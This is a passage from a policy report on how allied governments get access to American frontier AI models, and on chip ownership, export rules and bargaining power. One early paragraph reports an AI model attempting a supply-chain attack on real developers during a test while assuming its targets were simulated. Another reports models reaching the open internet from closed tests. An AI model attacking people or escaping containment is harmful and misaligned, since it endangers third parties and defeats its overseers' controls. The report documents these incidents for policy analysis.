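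The official's explanation describes a queue more than a ban, with American testers first and British testers second. Executive Order 14409 similarly gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get access. Being second would matter little to AISI if developers waited for it to finish. But a developer in a close race has good reason to release a model as soon as the Americans are done, leaving the British to test it after release, if at all. British testers therefore need a promise of enough time before release as well as access, and neither government has announced one.

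The White House had some reason for caution. In July, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during an AISI test run without safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe this as an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning an attempt to tamper with software that other people rely on. They reran the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often assumed without good grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

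An unfiltered model can therefore be dangerous in a foreign government's laboratory. But Anthropic reported four incidents in September in which Claude models had reached the open internet during its own supposedly closed tests. Keeping models from British testers would not have made American tests safer, but better containment would have addressed the risk in both countries. None of the reports connect the July incident with the hold.

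### Consent, executive pressure and law

Britain needs the developer's consent to get access to a model. The United States also has voluntary agreements, but its government can restrict a company's exports if relations go badly. The European Union can demand access under its AI Act.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Developer's consent | Voluntary agreements, with executive pressure behind them | AI Act, articles 91 and 92 |
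| What officials can ask for | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Early access, often with safeguards removed | Documents, and access to the model for an evaluation |
| Cost of refusing | Bad publicity | No penalty in the announced agreements, but a risk of export controls | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known results by late 2026 | Over 30 models tested by October 2025; later Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 through talks; no Mythos 5.1 as of September |
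| Power to delay a release | None | None for CAISI; the White House delayed GPT-5.6 by request | No routine approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Under article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to provide documents and information about a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the act, article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious harms that could spread across the EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

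The EU AI Act is the only one of the three arrangements under which a company breaks the law by refusing a test. It still does not reliably guarantee a test before release, because developers do not have to wait for the AI Office's approval and the act covers only models placed on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so European officials would have struggled to claim a right to examine it.

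The Europeans seem to have gained access to these models through negotiation. According to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted cyber defenders, in May 2026, when British testers had used Anthropic's Mythos but apparently no EU government or company had. Anthropic had also skipped a European Parliament hearing on Mythos's risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and with Mythos 5.1 already out. The AI Act's new powers had taken effect only weeks earlier and may have made Anthropic more willing to give access, although a different office holds those powers.

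Britain was testing Mythos 5 by July, about two months before ENISA, though no law entitled it to. Voluntary access can come sooner than access required by law when a company trusts the testers and wants their help. But neither the British institute's good relations with Anthropic nor the European law got Mythos 5.1 to testers before its launch. If Washington was behind the decision not to share the model earlier, as seems likely, its influence mattered more than whether a partner relied on consent or law.

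American officials had used informal pressure before the executive order. By early May, the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to give more organizations access to Mythos, according to Claims Journal. Officials can apply this kind of pressure quickly, including to models that no statute covers, but its use depends on who is in office and what they want. CAISI has no basis in legislation, though some members of Congress have proposed one. Its previous director was reportedly forced out within days of starting. A future administration could run many more tests than this one, or close the center.

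*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain governs AI, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of a "power to stop". The government's plans in October were more modest. According to Butcher, Narayan was preparing amendments that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. These would not give AISI any new right to access models.

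The committee soon had its own dispute over access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had written a report in October on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic declined to give the committee the full version. The company argued that publishing the redacted parts could help other developers move faster. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered on December 4 that this did not prevent Anthropic from sharing those parts in confidence. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the company a week to do so. Anthropic may trust AISI, a testing institute, with more than it trusts MPs, but any British body that relies on a company's consent can do little more than repeat its request if the company refuses.

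### Sharing findings without sharing the model

A government that cannot get access to a model may still learn what others have found. According to the UK Cabinet Office, the renewed partnership between Britain and Canada is meant to work this way, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Intelligence agencies have used these channels for decades, so the channels can carry details that a testing institute would not publish, such as how to get past a model's safeguards.

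Most of what Britain can tell Canada about American models depends on AISI's access to them. If the September hold had lasted, AISI would have had less and less to report about the newest models, and Canada would have lost information because of a decision it had no part in. Developers or the US government can still supply information directly.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement of December 5, 2026, they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), The Record reported that the agency considered the discovery new and valid, saw no immediate threat, and confirmed that the weaknesses affect algorithms now in use.

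For defense, a briefing like this may be nearly as useful as the model. A bank needs to know which systems to replace and how urgently, and it can replace them without running the model that found the flaw. The US government also cannot take back what it has told the British, though it can have a model withheld at any time.

The disadvantage is that the sender chooses what to pass on and when. British officials could assess the weaknesses they heard about, but they could not use the unreleased models to look for others, for instance in software that only British hospitals use. They also learned of the weaknesses later than the American government, so they had less time to prepare. That delay could do great harm if attackers find a weakness independently, but little otherwise.

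### Influence that depends on permission

The British government says AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. The government has an interest in praising its own institute, but the claim is plausible because a developer that learns of a weakness in its safeguards before launch can fix it quietly, and would usually want to. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". If he is right, American companies and officials lose useful warnings when they exclude AISI.

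Influence of this kind works best on problems that the developer also wants to solve. In a Commons debate reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. Testers may have been looking for other dangers, or may have warned Grok's developer, xAI, in vain, so the example does not prove that the tests failed. AISI had no power to make xAI hold the model back.

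Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, is more pessimistic about access. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington may therefore see foreign institutes' testing of American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The White House's reversal a month later counts against the strongest version of his prediction, but it does not refute his reasoning, since the administration lifted the hold but can still impose another.

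The evidence suggests that AISI has limited influence. It can affect how safe a model is when it reaches the public, including the American public, and people in countries without access can learn from its published tests. It would keep its methods and trained staff through another hold, though their knowledge would quickly become outdated as new models came out. But a White House request was apparently enough to interrupt its work, and Britain regained access through persuasion. The 2024 agreement to share models and the Technology Prosperity Deal's clause on the two institutes did not prevent the interruption.

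The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute which depends on companies volunteering for tests "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help against a company that did not want to be tested. It would help less if the American government had asked the company not to allow the test, because the company would then have to defy one of the two governments. The company could avoid that choice by releasing the model late in Britain or not at all, and British hospitals and cyber defenders would have to wait for it or go without.

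## Where the chips, developers and users are

American companies developed the models that British testers had to wait for in 2026, and a few American companies own most of the chips that such models run on. AI users live all over the world. Any effect of partnerships on access or control should eventually appear in statistics on chips, developers and users, but those statistics come from different sources and measure different things.

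### Chips by location and by owner

Most of the figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the maximum number of calculations a chip can do per second by the maximum for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The conversion is approximate because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task.

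Customs records help show where chips end up, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China had about 18% of the chips by number but a smaller share of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

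Epoch AI estimates ownership separately, using chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

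The 72% of compute located in the United States only partly overlaps with the 71% that the five companies own. The five companies often build data centers abroad, and other firms also own chips in the United States.

The two estimates for China, 10% by location and 5% by ownership, are more consistent than they look, because the ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's compute, the world has about 20 million and China about 10% of that. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also warn that figures on China's AI clusters cover only verified systems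 and should be treated as lower bounds.

A complete breakdown of each country's chips by owner would be more useful for studying partnerships. Epoch AI is building a database of individual sites from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global compute, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) apply the same distinction to the whole supply chain, from materials to finished services. They separately count the positions held by a country's companies and those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Swiss territory has only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory has four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor where it operates is enough alone to establish government control.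 Vietnam's government can regulate a foreign factory but can't tell its owner which customers to serve, and the Swiss government may have little say over what a Swiss company does abroad.

### Developers and their models

Companies that train frontier models often rent their chips. The table gives the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column lists the main owners of the chips.

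| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta |
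| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceX |

All five are American or have an American owner. OpenAI and Anthropic make two of the leading families of models but own very few chips, so they depend on suppliers, some of them also competitors, to train their models. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, so a foreign government planning a rival would have to catch up with a company whose capacity is still growing.

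Epoch AI thinks these five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of the total. Much of the rest runs other products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A shortage of chips among frontier developers would therefore not necessarily mean a worldwide shortage, since the owners of these other chips could reassign some of them.

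Counts of models by country give a rougher picture. American developers released 104 notable language models in 2025 and Chinese developers 62, according to a chart in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), which is based on Epoch's data. South Korea had nine, Europe six and Britain two. "Notable" is a much looser category than "frontier", and a small research model counts as much as a flagship.

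*Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (Our World in Data, 2026) counts only models that took more than 10²³ calculations to train. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because that much training can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a leading system costs hundreds of millions. The count assigns each model to the location of its authors' main organization, which works poorly for a developer such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner.

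Poleg, who charts Epoch's database on the website *Old/New*, adds up training compute for each year, which gives large models more weight, and splits international models equally between the countries involved. By August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the estimated training compute for frontier models. However, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. Revenue understates the reach of Chinese models, since people can download open weights without paying.

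### People who use AI

Microsoft's estimates of AI use, the most widely cited, cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, up from 17.8% in the first. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3% and Singapore followed with 64.3%, the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported, using Microsoft's figures.

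The United States ranked only 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The article lists the Emirates at 70.1%, but this is probably a copying error, because Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the same figure for the first quarter. Average use was 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was growing.

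Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concludes from the United States' ranking that leading in infrastructure and models is not enough for wide use. Wide use also doesn't seem to require making the leading models, since the Emirates and Singapore reached the top of the ranking without doing so.

Where most users live depends on population as well as these rates. Roughly 220 million Americans and 5.3 billion people worldwide are between 15 and 64, so Microsoft's rates imply that about 7% of the world's users live in the United States, which receives 78% of new compute. The Emirates, with its small population, has less than 1% of users.

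Microsoft, which sells AI, bases its estimates on anonymized activity on its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries without enough data get a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data from the company Similarweb instead and could serve as a check. Both methods measure ordinary use, the lowest of the five levels of access. They may count a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who works with one all day, and they don't show whether a country's hospitals can get the newest model.

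### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each holder's share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Access to AI can be widely dispersed while control over it is highly concentrated. The index is the sum of the squares of each holder's share. It is 1 when one holder has everything and approaches zero when there are very many small holders. Suppose three developers supply all of a country's AI, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If users are spread equally over 100 countries, the index for users is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 for the developers and exactly 100 for the users.

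The table gives rough calculations based on the real figures. A range or a minimum means that the published shares do not cover every holder.

| What the holders share | Counted by company | Counted by country |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | Not available | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | At least 0.11 | At least 0.50 |
| Compute used by the five developers, December 2025 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
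| Notable language models, 2025 | Not available | 0.44, with Europe as one country |

The company figure for compute by owner assumes that the four companies other than Google are the same size, which gives the lowest possible score. The country figure treats all five companies as a single American holder, so the same chips score more than four times as high. The score of 1.00 for the five developers depends on which companies Epoch chose, because adding a Chinese developer would lower it.

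Counting by company is more relevant to a hospital worried about prices or a technical failure, while counting by country is more relevant to one worried about an export order like the one in June 2026.

No comparable index is available for users by country, but one would almost certainly be much lower. A country with 20% of all users would add only 0.04 to the index, and the United States, with about 7%, would add about 0.005.

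The index is seriously limited because it treats a share of compute as a share of power, but some small holders can cut off supply to others. Taiwan has a small share of the world's AI compute, yet a halt in its packaging plants would stop most new supply. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply chain.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

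Most of the agreements covered so far do not change the distribution of chips. The American arrangements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia do, because the US government approved specific quantities for specific buyers. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports to G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the approval lets both companies buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total.

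Either way, this is a modest amount of compute. If each GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s, 35,000 GB300s equal nearly 90,000 H100s, and 70,000 equal 175,000. The larger figure is about a tenth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025 and less than 1% of the world's compute. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The Gulf companies could therefore train a model of that scale, and could certainly run open-weight models for national services, but they could not match the compute that the American developers devote to training and experiments.

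The approval depends on security and reporting requirements meant to keep the chips from reaching China. Soliman thinks such standards can win customers by encouraging emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. The New Lines Institute (2026) similarly favors expanding cooperation with the Emirates alongside a multitier chip security system. Both proposals would widen access to compute while letting the US government keep the power to set terms.

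Who owns and operates the chips varies by project. HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42 has close ties to the Emirati ruling family, so the chips they buy for themselves are Gulf-owned. At the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, however, the companies planned for G42 to build the data center and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. If exports followed that division, the Emirates' share of world compute would rise quickly by location but much more slowly by ownership.

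The November figure covers chips authorized for purchase, so it can't show how many had been delivered and were running a year later. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, devotes a chapter to what remains uncertain about the two partnerships. It recommends that Washington replace individual transactions with a general framework. A framework would also help other governments see what they would have to do to get chips.

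Hosting also brings risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to hurt a rival may increasingly target its data centers. A host country could be attacked because of whose machines it houses. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

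### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The Gulf approvals were for two named buyers, but the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant for many countries. Under the program, groups of American companies propose complete export packages covering chips, data centers, cloud services, models, security and applications. They must name the target countries and explain who would own and operate the equipment. The government can then back the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

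A package could give a country with no AI industry a working system much sooner than it could build one. But the order does not exempt packages from export controls, and its purpose is to spread American technology and reduce reliance on rivals' technology. Much will depend on who owns the machines. Selling them to a local operator would make ownership less concentrated, while a package in which an American company owns them and sells the service would change only where they are located.

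Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, does not allocate chips. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine other members signed a declaration in San Francisco, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No European Union (EU) country signed, although the EU and several European governments had joined the group in June.

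The ten governments called for more diverse suppliers and for joint protection of sensitive technology against illicit transfers. They agreed on common definitions of what needs protecting and set up five working groups on subjects such as secure production and AI adoption in strategic sectors. The declaration creates no legal duties, tariffs or trade bans, and any concrete measure depends on later decisions.

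The shared definitions probably matter most. If ten governments describe sensitive technology the same way, they can more easily coordinate their export rules, and chips will be harder to divert through any of them. A working group also gives partners a place to object before Washington acts, which is roughly what the Emirati official Omran Sharaf had asked for in June. But the partners have no vote on American rules. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't".

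### The November 2026 license rule

The Commerce Department's press release on a new chip rule has the same date as the San Francisco declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on November 19 without the usual prior comment period.

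One part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. No license is needed if the final recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. For example, if a Malaysian cloud company and Microsoft each ordered the same chips for a building outside Kuala Lumpur, the supplier would need a license for the Malaysian company's order but would only have to report Microsoft's.

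Another part applies worldwide and requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked data centers. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or may "face future export restrictions".

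Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. There is some evidence of this for Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since two countries' customs statistics can differ for other reasons.

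The exclusion for American companies has a plausible security reason. Officials can more easily inspect a company's records and prosecute its managers if its headquarters are in the United States. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, regardless of how carefully each firm guards its chips. A Singaporean bank that has never diverted a chip still needs a license because of where its head office is. How much this matters depends on how fast the department grants licenses. A local company loses little if a license takes weeks, but if it takes a year, customers will probably rent from an American competitor, and the five countries will host more machines that foreigners own.

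Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration but still ended up on the list of five. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the Emirates and Qatar, which also signed. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed too, and they still face no such country-wide requirement. Membership of Pax Silica therefore does not seem to determine who needs a license. The department's view of diversion risk fits the pattern better.

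The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on model weights that would have sorted countries into tiers. Companies no longer face that general control on weights, but the department can still restrict a model by letter, as it did in the order against Anthropic. The new rule may change too, since the department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

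### Whether partnerships caused the pattern

The timing is evidence against the simple claim that the partnerships produced the American share of AI compute. The five largest owners already held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, more than a year before the first Technology Prosperity Deal, and their share was rising by the time Britain signed in September 2025. Similarly, AI use in the Emirates had reached 59.4% in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), before the Commerce Department authorized the chips for G42.

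Partnerships could still have strengthened a trend they did not start, but so could other causes, including access to electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) examines where companies choose to build data centers. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modeled the investment returns and found that how soon a site can get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks. A country with a weak grid would therefore attract few chips with or without an agreement. Britain's experience at Loughton, where the grid could offer no electricity until the 2030s, fits this explanation.

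Chips are also scarce. Manufacturers need years to add capacity, so chips go to whoever ordered early and can pay the most, usually the large American companies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the shortage gives the United States both more leverage and more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use. Export controls also reduce China's share of the chips, which raises the share of everyone else, including America, whatever agreements other countries sign.

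Washington tends to sign AI agreements with governments that already have money, chip factories, cheap energy or large markets, and these countries would probably have adopted AI quickly anyway. Comparing them with all other countries would therefore overstate the agreements' effect on adoption.

Even a comparison over time can mislead if it covers too short a period. South Korea and Japan both signed deals in October 2025. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AI use rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan, while the world average rose by only one percentage point. In Thailand, one of the five countries that now need chip licenses, it rose from 12.4% to 13.4%. Thailand gained fewer percentage points than the two partners, but its use grew by about 8% relative to its starting point, close to the roughly 9% in South Korea and 10% in Japan. One quarter's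 growth is not enough to tell whether a partnership raised use or something else did, such as a popular new app.

A better comparison would track, over several years, partner countries and similar countries without an agreement, starting well before any partner signed. Researchers would record each country's compute by location and by owner, its developers' training compute and its rate of AI use. If the two groups followed similar trends before the signing and diverged afterwards, the agreement would be a more credible cause, particularly if electricity supply and export rules had not changed at the same time. Recording which models each country's institutions could use and who could withdraw them would also help, because none of the present datasets measures that directly.

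The November rule is unusually well suited to such a study because it changed the treatment of five countries on a known date and exempted American recipients. Epoch's import data could show whether shipments to Malaysia or Thailand fall relative to shipments to neighbors without the new requirement. Measuring the American-owned share of chips in the five countries would require breaking down Epoch's ownership data by country. The rule will have concentrated control if that share rises while local companies wait for licenses, but it will mainly have added paperwork if licenses arrive quickly and local companies keep their share.

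## How separate deals shift bargaining power

Two countries can make very different concessions for the same access to the same model. A government may pay money, but it may also drop a tax, relax a regulation or give up a Chinese supplier. Statistics on chips and users don't measure these concessions. How much a country concedes depends largely on its outside option, meaning the best it can do if the negotiation fails, and on how badly the supplier needs an agreement.

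### Power at the center of a network

The best-known theory of this kind of power is in *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It describes the world economy as a set of networks in which a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many links, so the hubs keep growing. Once most users depend on a hub, no user can easily leave without the others, which economists call lock-in. Companies build hubs to save money and increase profits, but a government with authority over a hub can use it for its own purposes.

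A state that controls a network's hub can use that control in two ways. It can cut others off from the hub or penalize them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone.

One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. The banks had also come to depend on governments, because the United States and its allies could use SWIFT to cut a country's banks off from much of world finance.

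A hub on its territory gives a government leverage only if domestic institutions let it give orders to the hub's owners. When Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019, American intelligence agencies could collect foreigners' data from American internet companies, but no agency could oblige those companies to cut foreigners off. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to fill that gap for AI models.

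Hosted models may also produce a panopticon effect. A foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with one sends the draft to a company under American jurisdiction, and American law gives officials considerable power to demand records about foreigners. It is not publicly known whether officials have used this power to read an ally's questions to a model.

Frontier AI does not fit the theory perfectly. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them, rather than a network. This affects lock-in, because a bank gains more from SWIFT when other banks use it too, but a hospital can summarize patient records equally well with a model that no other hospital has. The hospital could therefore stop using its model without waiting for others to do the same, which a bank can hardly do with SWIFT.

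The hospital can't easily switch because staff would have to learn a new tool, engineers would have to rewrite software, and regulators might have to approve the replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) therefore measures chokepoint power by switching costs, approval times, stocks and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as by market share. Europe starts from a weak position by most of these measures. According to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), it imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

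### Why pressure often fails

Drezner (2020) introduces *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume of responses to the theory. He accepts that states can use interdependence as a weapon but thinks officials and analysts see this power in too many places. For example, Russia's attempts to use its gas pipelines against its neighbors had uneven results.

Drezner's most useful point for partner governments is that a hub makes coercion more likely but not more successful. A government that controls a hub can act alone and with little harm to itself, so it will try more often. Yet American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela did not produce the concessions Washington wanted. The same sanctions did work on America's European allies, whose companies stopped business they wanted to continue. Drezner's earlier research on sanctions helps explain the contrast: a country gives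 way more readily when it does not expect further conflict with the other side. Partners are therefore easier to pressure than enemies, though governments usually have less reason to pressure them.

He adds that hubs are fragile in industries where a new invention can replace them and sturdier where competitors would need huge investments. Frontier AI has both features. A leading cluster of chips costs billions of dollars, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. An American model from two years ago therefore gives Washington little power. Its power comes from the newest models and lasts only while the United States keeps its lead.

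Another criticism is that companies contest state control more than the theory assumes. Gjesvik (2022) reached this conclusion in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, a study of the industry that builds and runs undersea cables. AI companies have also contested state control to some extent. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes, and RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend services. But a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic obeyed the June order the same evening. RUSI also warns that without a common industry standard, each laboratory has to negotiate with Washington alone, which is the same problem partner countries face.

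There is no sign that Washington used the June cut-off to extract anything from its allies. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes the order as a hasty reaction to a security flaw, using the only tool officials had. The halt to the US-UK technology deal over trade is a clearer case of bargaining, but there Washington withheld scientific cooperation rather than access to a model. So far there is no public case in which the US government threatened to withdraw a model to win a concession from an ally, although the theory explains why it could.

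### A worked example

Suppose access to an American model is worth 10 to a partner country, in whatever units its government uses to compare money with policy. Without a deal, the country would use another model worth 6. A deal therefore creates a gain of 4. If the two sides split this gain equally, the country pays 2 and keeps 8, which is 2 more than it could get on its own. As a formula:

price = (value of access − outside option) ÷ 2

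Now suppose the country builds the model into its hospitals and ministries, and replacing it would cost 3. When the contract comes up for renewal, the outside option has fallen from 6 to 3, so 7 is at stake and the price rises to 3.5. If the country had instead avoided switching costs and joined other partners to obtain an alternative worth 7 to each of them after costs, only 3 would be at stake and the price would fall to 1.5.

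| Situation | Outside option | Gain from a deal | Price | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost, no pool | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Switching cost of 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Pooled alternative | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Pooled alternative and switching cost of 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The country has the same access in every row, but the highest price is more than twice the lowest. A country that joins a pool but faces a switching cost pays more than a country with neither, so in this example avoiding lock-in saves more than joining a pool.

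The example assumes that both sides know all these values and bargain with equal skill and patience, that the supplier loses nothing if the talks fail, and that serving one more country costs it almost nothing. Under a different rule, the two sides would split the full 10 equally unless the country's outside option was worth more than 5, in which case the supplier would only have to match it. The price would then be 4 at first, 5 with the switching cost and 3 with the pool. Lock-in would still raise the price, and pooling would still lower it.

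A government that expects lock-in to raise its price at renewal can hold out for an equal discount on the first contract and lose nothing over the two. The free year of ChatGPT Plus for Maltese citizens might work like such a discount, although free trials are also ordinary marketing. Lock-in is a greater risk when one minister gets the credit for a cheap first contract and a successor has to negotiate the renewal.

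### How private offers break up a pool

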